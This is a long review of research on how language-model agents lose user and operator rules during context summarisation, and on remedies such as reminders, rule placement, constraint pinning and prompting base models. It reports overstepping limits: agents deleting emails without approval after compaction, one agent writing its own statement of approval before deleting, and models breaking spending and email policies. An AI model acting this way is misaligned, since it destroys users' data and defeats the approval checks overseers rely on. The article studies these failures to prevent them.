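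OpenClaw's instruction has a section for constraints and preferences, yet gpt-oss-120b still lost most of the rules when it used it.

Most methods kept a rule more often when it came later. With OpenClaw's instruction, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 per cent of rules from the first user message of a tool-use history, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the last message. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the instruction to summarise, which comes right after the history and so is closest to the late rules.

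To test this explanation, the researchers halved the history to 50,000 tokens, which shortens the distance most for early rules. Retention rose to 59 per cent for rules in the first message and 70 per cent for those in the middle, but only to 81 per cent for those in the last. A shorter history also contains less competing material, but that should have helped the late rules as well.

Users can make a rule slightly more likely to survive summarisation. In one comparison, introducing it as an important constraint raised retention from 24 to 38 per cent. Repeating it across the conversation also helped, though most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions.

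Results were better in real sessions. Salle and colleagues used a model to find 269 constraints that still applied when compaction began in 44 sessions of people working with a coding agent. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of the limits on what the agent could change or do. Part of the difference from the 17 per cent is probably because more than a third of the constraints described the product, which a summary needs to cover anyway. The sessions also used different models and software.

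Agents lose more rules when they summarise their context repeatedly, because each summary starts from the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.7, although the instruction to summarise explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

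### What agents do without the rule

Wang and colleagues also recreated Yue's situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest deletions but not delete anything until told. The software compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. Nobody approved a deletion, but the delete tool worked without approval.

The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the first message after compaction restated the rule, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

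The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of these (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37 per cent). This is good evidence that the omission mattered, but it is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide, because the researchers ran five sessions from each of 20 summaries. They also did not test agents that kept the full history, so some deletions might have happened at that stage of the task even without a summary.

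Restating the rule may have failed in some sessions because the summary had also changed the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. Even with the rule restated, one agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email, and another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules. Each session stated a rule, continued with ordinary work, and ended with a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call. With the rule visible, no model broke it. After the context was compacted into a summary, models broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs, compared with 47 per cent when nobody had stated it. In a sample of 81 compacted runs, agents never broke a rule that was still in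 the summary, but they broke 40 per cent of those that were missing.

The models' rates of rule-breaking ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Much of this variation came from the summaries. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7 per cent of runs with its own summaries, but in 53 per cent when Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 per cent with its own summaries to 13 per cent with GLM-5.1's. Chen ran each combination only 15 times, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

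Chen's overall figure also depends on a tight word limit for the summaries. In a separate test, tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 cut the share of surviving rules from 88 to 23 per cent and raised violations from 7 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues' summaries were much closer to 300 words than to 15. But Chen's histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and rules are more likely to disappear from longer ones.

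### Company rules, safety norms and the system prompt

Compaction increased violations of some rules far more than others. This table shows the average increase across the seven models in Chen's tests.

| Rule | Type | Rise in violations, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company policy | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Company policy | 62 |
| Send status reports through the set channel | Company policy | 43 |
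| Spend no more than $100 without approval | Company policy | 43 |
| Use only the approved data-centre region | Company policy | 33 |
| Don't destroy a live database | Safety norm | 14 |
| Don't read a secret access key | Safety norm | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Don't switch off security logs | Safety norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for company policies and 6 for safety norms. Models often refuse to destroy a live database whether or not the prompt forbids it, because training has put that norm into their weights, which compaction doesn't change. But a model couldn't have learned in training how one particular company wants its status reports sent. The smaller rise for safety norms therefore doesn't show that summaries preserve them better.

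Where the rule appeared mattered just as much. In a test of the five company policies on three models, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy came from the user, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool's output. When the policy was in the system prompt, violations didn't rise, because the software didn't summarise the system prompt.

Rules in the system prompt have this protection because the software preserves them, not because models give the system prompt more authority. The experiments on long lists found no general advantage for rules placed there, but those lists were never compacted. If the bicycle shop's software preserves the system prompt, the price rule is safe, but the customer's three-sentence limit could still be lost because it arrived in a user message.

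### Shortening is not the same as omission

Ying and colleagues tested whether agents break more rules after their context is summarised simply because they have less information about the task. They used four workplace tasks and five models, with 100 runs for each kind of context. Agents never broke the operator's rules when they had the full history or a summary that included those rules. When the summary left the rules out, agents broke them in 87 per cent of runs.

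This comparison is strong evidence that omitting the rules, not shortening the context, causes the harm. But the researchers removed the rules deliberately, so the comparison doesn't show how often summaries omit them in practice. They also chose four tasks where violations were common. Across all ten tasks in the group they chose from, the violation rate was 62 per cent.

A missing rule does no harm unless the agent can break it. In a further experiment on six other tasks, agents without the rules broke them in 55 per cent of runs when they had a tool for the forbidden action, and in none when they didn't. Agents that had the tool and could see the rules broke them in 9 per cent of runs.

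Shortening a history can help a model follow a rule, as long as the rule stays in the context. Wang and colleagues tested six rules about actions and answers, such as drafting emails rather than sending them. Without the rule, gpt-oss-120b complied 28 per cent of the time. With the rule at the start of a full 100,000-token history, it complied 73 per cent of the time. After compaction, which usually removed the rule, compliance was 32 per cent. When the researchers added the rule at the end of the shortened context, after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7 per cent.

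### When losing a rule changes little

The experiment in which agents rebuilt programs provides the main evidence against a large effect. Salle and colleagues examined 1,660 compactions in 60 runs, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before its first compaction. For each compaction and each of the three rules, they checked whether the summary had kept the rule and whether the agent broke it before the next compaction. Agents broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6 per cent) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

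This result conflicts less with the others than it seems to. Chen ended every test with a request that invited a violation, and Ying and colleagues gave the agent a tool for the forbidden action. Here, all 26 violations broke the rule against internet access, and an agent rebuilding a program might work through many compactions without any particular reason to go online.

The percentages also look small because every compaction and every rule counts separately. In at least 19 of the 60 runs, agents first broke a rule after a compaction. In 16 of those 19, the latest summary had omitted that rule. But summaries had omitted the rule in 79 per cent of all cases, so about 15 of the 19 would be expected even if the omission had no effect.

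There were too few violations to rule out a large effect either. If the cases were independent, the results would be consistent with either a 40 per cent reduction in the odds of a violation when a rule is dropped or an almost sevenfold increase. The comparison also mixes models that drop rules at very different rates.

Some agents were already breaking rules before their context was summarised. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in ten of those it did so before the first compaction. Deleting a rule can only increase violations if the rule was preventing some. Rules did prevent violations in Chen's tests, where a visible rule cut them from 47 per cent to zero.

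Real coding sessions showed a difference in the same direction as the rebuilding experiment. Agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19 per cent). This difference, like the experiment's, could be due to chance. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

Developers are unlikely to notice from task scores that rules have been lost. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues point out that agents in such benchmarks can recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules exist only in the context.

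### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the model writing the summary to preserve every lasting rule. On the difficult chat histories, Wang and colleagues found that this raised retention from 1 to 25 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

A separate register worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting instruction to a list. After compaction, the software put the list after the summary. The register kept 90 per cent of rules in chat histories and 94 to 95 per cent in the other two kinds, and compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent. Reading one message at a time probably makes the job easier, because the model doesn't have to find the rule among 100,000 tokens of other text.

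The test rules were fairly easy to recognise, since each began with "For the rest of this session." A user's passing remark that she dislikes jazz would be harder to classify. The small model also searched only user messages for rules, so it would miss a company policy that the agent had read in a document. The procedure filtered out duplicates but had no step for deleting a rule that the user had withdrawn.

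Chen's remedy, *constraint pinning*, stores rules in a block that the software excludes from compaction. After each summary, it reinserts the rules word for word and checks that they are still there. Pinning brought violations back to zero in all seven models, using about 47 tokens, and still worked when the block contained 15 other rules. Agents also completed 99 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was in the full history, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

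Pinning works only for rules that the software can quote, and Chen doesn't try to cover unstated ones. Neither method guarantees compliance, since 13 sessions had deletions even after the rule was restated. For actions hard to undo, developers can also make the tool require approval. A delete tool that required Yue's confirmation would have protected her emails regardless of what the summary left out.

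## Do reminders and better placement restore compliance?

Pinning and rule registers restore a rule that a summary has dropped. If the rule is still in the context but the model has stopped following it, the easiest remedy is to restate it near the request.

### Repeating the rules at the end

In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) inserted up to six rules between the questions in 71 conversations about images, each up to 20 turns long. One rule was to start every sentence with the letter S, and another was to use at most four sentences. Each rule applied to all later answers, and a program checked compliance. On average, three models followed 81 per cent of the rules at the first turn and 64 per cent at the twentieth. The researchers then repeated the test with a copy of every rule so far at the end of the prompt.

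| Model | Rules followed, no copy | Rules followed, copy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The paper reports an average gain of 22.3 points. Epstein and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty was in finding the rules, but the copy both brought the rules closer to the answer and gathered scattered rules into one list. The list might have helped anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers generated four responses at each turn, all four followed every rule only 43 per cent of the time even with the copy, up from 16 per cent without it.

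Mittal (2026) reports in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* that a reminder restores compliance almost completely. Three models wrote a short text under one formatting rule and then did a second task, such as answering a trivia question or solving maths problems. The second task lowered compliance from 86–89 per cent to as little as 67 per cent. In another version of the prompt, Mittal labelled the rule as important and ended by telling the model to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance was 90–100 per cent with this version.

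However, the prompts with the reminder also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In one failure without the reminder, o4-mini ended a rap song with "Peace!", as the rule required, and then added a summary of a news article. That mistake was possible only because the prompt also asked for the song.

A further experiment by Mittal is a better test because it compared prompts of the same kind with and without the closing reminder. Each prompt had one to five rules and up to three maths problems. The reminder raised the share of responses that followed every rule by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. With 120 prompts per setting, even the largest gain could be due to chance. The reminder referred to the rules without restating them, and the prompts were short, so the rules were already close to the end. The result therefore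 doesn't contradict the gains in long conversations.

### What a reminder should contain

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in the conversations where four models played a student with ADHD. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average rating started between 26 and 28 in every condition.

| Reminder | When the model received it | Reduction in rate of drift | Final rating |
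|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | Fixed schedule | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences pointing to the persona | After detected drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full description of the persona | Fixed schedule | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full description of the persona | After detected drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Instruction about the specific lapse | After detected drift | 87% | 18.9 |

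Sending reminders when the model showed signs of drift had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule, and it typically used four or five reminders instead of three. Repeating the full description in a reminder worked somewhat better than referring back to it, although Leins and colleagues call this advantage tentative.

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. With the fixed schedule, the rating hardly changed between two checks with a reminder in between, but fell by about five points without one. The five-point figure includes the early decline before any reminder, which makes the contrast look larger.

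The specific instructions worked best, but the test favoured them. A monitoring model received the judges' ratings for each of 18 symptoms and instructed the student model to show particular symptoms more or less. The same judges then rated the same 18 symptoms, so the instructions partly prepared the model for the test. The method also needed four judges and a monitor, which would be expensive in an ordinary product. When a program can check a rule, detecting a lapse takes almost no computation. For example, the bicycle shop's software could send the model a message that its last price left out the tax.

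### Moving the rule to where the model applies it

In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) moved a rule within a document without changing its wording. The document was part of a specification for converting database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and the rule set how models should write text parameters. Models followed it 23 per cent of the time when it was a paragraph at the end and 42 per cent when it was a row in the main decision table. With the rule in both places, compliance was 34 per cent. Without the rule, 19 per cent of parameters still complied.

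A model converting a parameter probably needs the table anyway, so a rule placed there has the cue that standing rules usually lack. But the experiment used only 31 pieces of code and two models, and one model produced nearly all the effect. Its compliance ranged from 38 to 78 per cent depending on where the rule was, while the other's stayed between 3 and 6 per cent.

The finding that two copies are worse than one is weaker still. The gap between them was just eight points, while the measured effect of the specification typically varied by about 14 points when Grynets and colleagues reran identical tests on 25 pieces of code. That variation is only a rough guide, because they measured it for agreement between models, not for compliance. Both copies were also in the same document, so the result is little evidence of what happens when a rule is repeated many turns later.

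Adding about 1,900 tokens of guidance on how to use the rules didn't improve compliance, which was 39 per cent with the guidance and 42 per cent without it. The guidance covered which documents took priority and what to do when none of them settled a question.

### Changing attention or memory

A developer who runs an open model can also change how it processes the rules. *Split-softmax*, from Li and colleagues, raises the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. If that share is $\pi$ in some attention head, the method changes each weight $a_j$ as follows:

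$$a'_j=\frac{\pi^{k}}{\pi}\,a_j\ \text{ (system prompt)}\qquad\qquad a'_j=\frac{1-\pi^{k}}{1-\pi}\,a_j\ \text{ (all other tokens)}$$

The weights still add up to 1, and the system prompt's share rises from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, a share of 1 per cent becomes 10 per cent. The method also slows dilution. With the same $k$, if added text cuts the original share to a hundredth of its earlier value, the adjusted share falls only to a tenth.

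Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, using LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations. Both methods made the model follow its prompt better but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax did as well as repetition or better, and it used no extra context. When they set both methods to cause a similar small loss, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better late.

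*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps rules in a separate memory. It looks for lasting instructions in the user's messages and puts them, word for word, at the start of every prompt. It also compresses the model's earlier replies and drops turns that seem irrelevant to the current question. With Mistral-7B, the method raised GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions from 5.76 to 8.18 out of 10. Responses took about 7 per cent longer in the longest conversations. The method involves training two small adapters, so it isn't purely a change to the prompt.

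When the researchers removed the rule memory and the software selected past turns only by similarity, the rating fell to 1.95. A rule such as starting every reply with the letter O resembles hardly any question a user might ask, so the software left it out.

With the rule memory in place, removing the full text of all the model's earlier replies from the prompt also raised the rating, from 6.63 to 7.89. The rules were at the start in both cases, so their position can't explain the gain. One possible reason is that the model no longer had its own lapses to imitate. But an assistant usually needs some of its earlier replies, and the full method, which kept selected ones, did slightly better than removing them all.

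### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides appear to disagree about where rules belong in a long prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents near the top, above the instructions, examples and question. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, written for GPT-5.5, suggests putting instructions first, then examples, and then reference material near the end, though it adds that the best order may vary between models.

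OpenAI and Anthropic both put the question last. In OpenAI's layout, the reference material comes at the end of the developer's message, and the user's question follows in a separate message. The arithmetic experiment supports putting the question last, although it never tested a question at the start. On an older page, Anthropic reported that putting the question at the end gave a benefit of up to 30 per cent in its own tests, but its current advice on long prompts doesn't repeat the figure.

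The evidence doesn't show which order is better for standing rules. McMillan moved a rule within a short file, and Eliav moved rules between channels without a long document in between. The closest evidence is from Guo and colleagues, who found that the GPT-5 models followed preferences less well when unrelated chats came after those preferences. That favours either Anthropic's order or a reminder after the documents. OpenAI's reasons for its order are partly practical, because reference material often changes between requests and a stable beginning is cheaper to process.

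Anthropic also recommends adding reminders to the user's turn in very long conversations, which fits the results of Epstein and colleagues.

### What the remedies cost

Repeating instructions adds tokens, and a chat model normally receives the whole history again with every request. If a developer repeats a 1,000-token system prompt before each of 50 user messages and leaves the copies in the history, the context grows by 50,000 tokens and the model processes about 1.3 million extra input tokens over the conversation. A 30-token reminder adds only 1,500 tokens to the context and about 38,000 to the total. If the software removes each reminder after one reply, the total falls to 1,500.

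Prompt caching makes some of this cheaper. The provider stores the hidden states of a prompt's tokens and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. If a developer edits a rule in the system prompt, the stored states after the edit can't be reused. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how to avoid this by adding a new system message at the point where the instruction becomes relevant. This leaves the earlier text unchanged and still gives the instruction the authority of a system message.

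Emphasis can make a model apply a rule too widely. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse a tool if the prompt introduces it with "CRITICAL: You MUST". It recommends plainer wording and an explanation of why a rule exists. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses little formatting, so a long instruction against bullet points can make it leave out structure that the content needs. Reminders to respect a user's preferences can also make a model apply those preferences too widely.

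Better placement also makes models more likely to follow bad rules. One table row in the study by Grynets and colleagues included a faulty example of how to declare an array. The models wrote no invalid declarations of this kind without the specification, but wrote ten with it.

A model might also talk about a rule instead of following it, as Xiang's small model sometimes did. The reminder experiments measured compliance, so they don't show how often a reminder causes this.

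### A layout for the bicycle shop

Suppose the bicycle shop puts its sixty-page catalogue in the prompt and expects long conversations. It could arrange the text in this order:

1. **The shop's rules, in the system prompt.** The price rule goes into the template for recommending a product, as "price in euros, with tax included", because the model needs the template when it writes a price. The evidence for this is the move from a closing paragraph to the decision table, which helped only one of two models. Putting the rules first also lets the provider cache them, and software that summarises long conversations often leaves the system prompt alone.
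2. **The catalogue.** It is the same for every customer, so the provider can cache it too. This is OpenAI's order. Anthropic would put the catalogue above the rules, and the shop could try both.
3. **The conversation, ending with the customer's question.** Both companies put the question after the documents, and the arithmetic experiment supports this.
4. **A short reminder.** It restates the rules for this answer, such as "Give prices in euros with tax included. Use at most three sentences." The gains in *MMMT-IF* support putting the rules at the end, and the ADHD conversations give some support for restating them rather than pointing back to them. The software removes the reminder after the reply to save tokens.

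A program can count the sentences in each reply, compare any price with the catalogue, and send the reply back with a description of any mistake it finds. In the database experiment, giving the models their own error messages for one round cut errors from 85 to 46 and cost three cents. A comparable revision of the specification cost 41 cents and met none of the researchers' three expectations. For the rule about uncertainty, the shop has to rely on the prompt and occasional reviews by a person or a judge model.

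The shop should test the reminder on its own model before paying for it in every conversation. If compliance is 80 per cent without the reminder and 90 per cent with it, the shop would need about 200 conversations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

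## Can examples in a prompt replace training a model to be an assistant?

The remedies in the last section are meant for models that developers have already trained as assistants. A base model, which hasn't had this training, may respond to a question by repeating it or listing similar ones, as web pages often do. Between 2021 and 2024, several research teams tried to get useful answers from base models by putting sample conversations in the prompt. If this worked as well as training, companies could steer a model through its prompt alone.

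*LIMA* (2023) introduced the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which gives a reason to expect examples in a prompt to work. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and that later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough, and *LIMA* used just 1,000 for fine-tuning.

### Fourteen conversations, and how to do without them

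In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried prompting. Their prompt held 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. With this prompt, models more often chose the better of two responses in about 200 test cases, and larger models did so more often than smaller ones. The prompt also improved the models' choices in cases about harm, although the assistant in the conversations never refused anything.

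A prompt that long takes up context and computing power in every conversation. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced *context distillation*, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. The training minimises

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(X\mid C)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the new model, without the prompt, gives every text the same probability as the original did with it.

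Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's text has a different effect from putting the prompt in its context. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its context predicts that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list becomes better at predicting such lists, but it doesn't predict that the next text it is given will begin with 64. Context distillation trains the model to predict 64, as if the list were in its context.

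People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53 per cent of the time. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a newer version of distillation, in which the model writes its own responses without the prompt. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards those of a teacher model that sees the prompt. This corrects the kind of text the model will actually produce.

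Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to be enough to replace training. For example, a model that imitates an honest-seeming assistant might imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

### From retrieved examples to three fixed ones

Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, chose different examples for each request. Software searched 9,716 prompts paired with GPT-3.5-turbo replies, picked about nine pairs that resembled the request, and placed them before the request, with the closest match last. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. All four models in the table have 13 billion weights.

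| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, no examples | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 base, random examples | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 base, similar examples | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned by Meta | 84.1% |

Random examples produced about three quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement came from showing the base model what a reply looks like. Its refusals were less dependable. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, the model sometimes declined and sometimes complied. The five examples closest to this request included two refusals and three ordinary replies, and Han suspects this mix caused the inconsistency.

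*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests URIAL, a method that uses the same prompt for every request. The 1,011-token prompt contains general rules for an assistant and three example questions with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, often a numbered list, and a short summary. OpenAI's models rated the results from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, while its fine-tuned version scored 4.44. Llama-2-70B with URIAL also scored slightly higher than its fine-tuned version, but Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its own.

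The same team looked for direct evidence that training changes only style. They had Llama 2 Chat write responses and checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7 per cent of the time and among its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The remaining tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and the two models' predictions became more similar as a response went on.

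These figures make training look less important than it is. The base model always saw what the chat model had written so far, so it only had to continue the chat model's response rather than write its own. Even at these rates, a 200-token response would contain about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three. If one of them is "sorry" in the first sentence, it may determine whether the model refuses.

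### A harder test

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench. In this test, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10. The table shows five of the nine base models, each next to a version fine-tuned by its maker.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
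|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored fine-tuning on only two of the nine models, Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, and only on first answers. Lin and colleagues had tested both models. Across all nine, URIAL scored an average of 0.8 points lower than fine-tuning on first answers and 2.0 points lower on follow-ups. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-weight model's first-answer score rose by 0.1 points with URIAL and by 1.6 with Meta's fine-tuning. URIAL's early success was therefore partly due to the weak fine-tuning it was compared with.

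URIAL's performance was also partly due to how its software picked tokens, which was to always take the most probable one and penalise repetition. With those settings but no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

Adding more examples stopped improving scores for first answers after 10 to 30 examples, even when the context had room for many more. Choosing the examples carefully was more effective. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, and the best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. That gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they used MT-Bench results to choose the example.

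Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples. For Mistral-7B v0.2, the two methods were almost equal on answers to first questions with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match prompting with 20 to 30. Fine-tuning was clearly better on answers to follow-up questions. Adding single-question examples to the prompt made these answers worse, eventually worse than those of the base model with no examples.

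Part of this gap arose because the examples showed only one turn each. Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns each raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71, about a point below the fine-tuned version's 7.73.

### Good answers without obedience

URIAL's prompt contains written rules as well as examples, but removing the rules hardly changed the MT-Bench scores. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found something similar by removing parts of the prompt in turn. On a five-point scale, Llama-2-70B scored 4.83 with the full prompt, 4.73 with only the examples, and 3.81 with everything except the examples. The rules did affect safety. Adding them to the examples raised Llama-2-7B's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, while its helpfulness score fell slightly.

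The same researchers ran IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable rules such as a word limit. The table gives the average of its four accuracy measures.

| Llama 2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no added prompt | 26.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Base with URIAL | 20.6% | 25.0% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples | 21.3% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 56,000 examples | 27.4% | 35.6% | 43.5% |
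| Llama 2 Chat | 41.5% | 44.3% | 45.5% |

URIAL, which puts three examples in the prompt, made the two smaller models worse at following explicit rules and left the largest almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples gave nearly the same results, so using a prompt can't be the whole problem. Neither set of examples seems to have taught the models to obey constraints. Fine-tuning on the 56,000 examples worked better, but their number may not be the only reason, because GPT-4 wrote them and people wrote LIMA's.

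This is a problem for the superficial alignment hypothesis if following rules counts as an ability rather than a style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) raises a similar objection. On maths and multi-step questions, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task did far better than one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples.

On factual questions, though, prompting had an advantage. Llama-2-70B got 34 per cent right with URIAL, compared with 29 per cent for the chat version. The base model without URIAL got 42 per cent, so both ways of making it an assistant reduced its accuracy.

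### Where the examples go

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested whether the position of examples matters. They tested ten open models in the chat format, with a system prompt and a user message. They moved a fixed block of five examples between four places and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Position of the examples | Average accuracy |
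|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of the user message, after the question | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou recommend placing examples early, but the three positions before the question were statistically indistinguishable on this test. Only placing the examples after the question clearly hurt performance. The question is then no longer the last thing the model reads, which also hurt many models' performance in the arithmetic experiment. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so without examples the models may often have failed to answer in the expected form.

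The best position also varied by model and task. Across eight tasks, Qwen-1.5B usually did best with examples in the system prompt, while Llama-3-70B usually did best with them at the start of the user message.

### Base models since 2025

The term "base model" has become less clear since these experiments. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that newer base models may have learned from the output of other language models. Olmo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, certainly did, because the data for a late stage of its base training include artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning, 83 per cent of which begin with "Okay".

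In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed how much such data can matter. They made Olmo-3-7B begin its answers to maths problems with two fixed tokens, a full stop with line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the data and repeated that stage of training, starting with "Chicken" worked as well as "Okay".

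The cue helped only when it came early. In a related test, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph of the answer raised accuracy from 38 per cent to between 69 and 71 per cent, but inserting it at the third to sixth lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 per cent.

This supports part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the model could already reason well and needed only a nudge. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how large a nudge different tasks need. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

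$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\,\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

$P$ is a program that adapts the model, and $P_\theta$ is that program with access to the model's weights. The program can contain a compressed prompt, fine-tuning examples or adapter weights. If the hypothesis is right, short programs should be enough for many difficult tasks.

The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, some in URIAL's style, and they brought modest gains. On IFEval, the base version of Olmo-3-7B needed a program of about 3 megabytes to reach its best score, 68.5 per cent. After the full assistant training, programs longer than about one kilobyte made little difference. That training included data for IFEval, which may explain part of the change. Still, the result suggests that a base model can learn to follow rules like IFEval's from fairly little information, though more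 than a short prompt supplies.

### Refusals and long conversations

Ratings of helpful answers can miss large differences in what a model refuses to do. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of Olmo-3-7B on 20 test items. Depending on how the prompt described the situation, the assistant version refused 19 to 34 percentage points more often and complied with harmful requests 13 to 23 points less often. The base version's prompt had no sample conversations, so the study doesn't show how much adding them, as URIAL does, could reduce these differences.

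Whether a base model refuses a request can also depend on the first few words of its response. When Wang and colleagues made Olmo-3-7B begin with "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Beginning with "Okay," made it refuse less and give more harmful answers. Because results for base models vary so much with the prompt, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests their tendencies with several prompts and both orders of the answer options, then averages the results.

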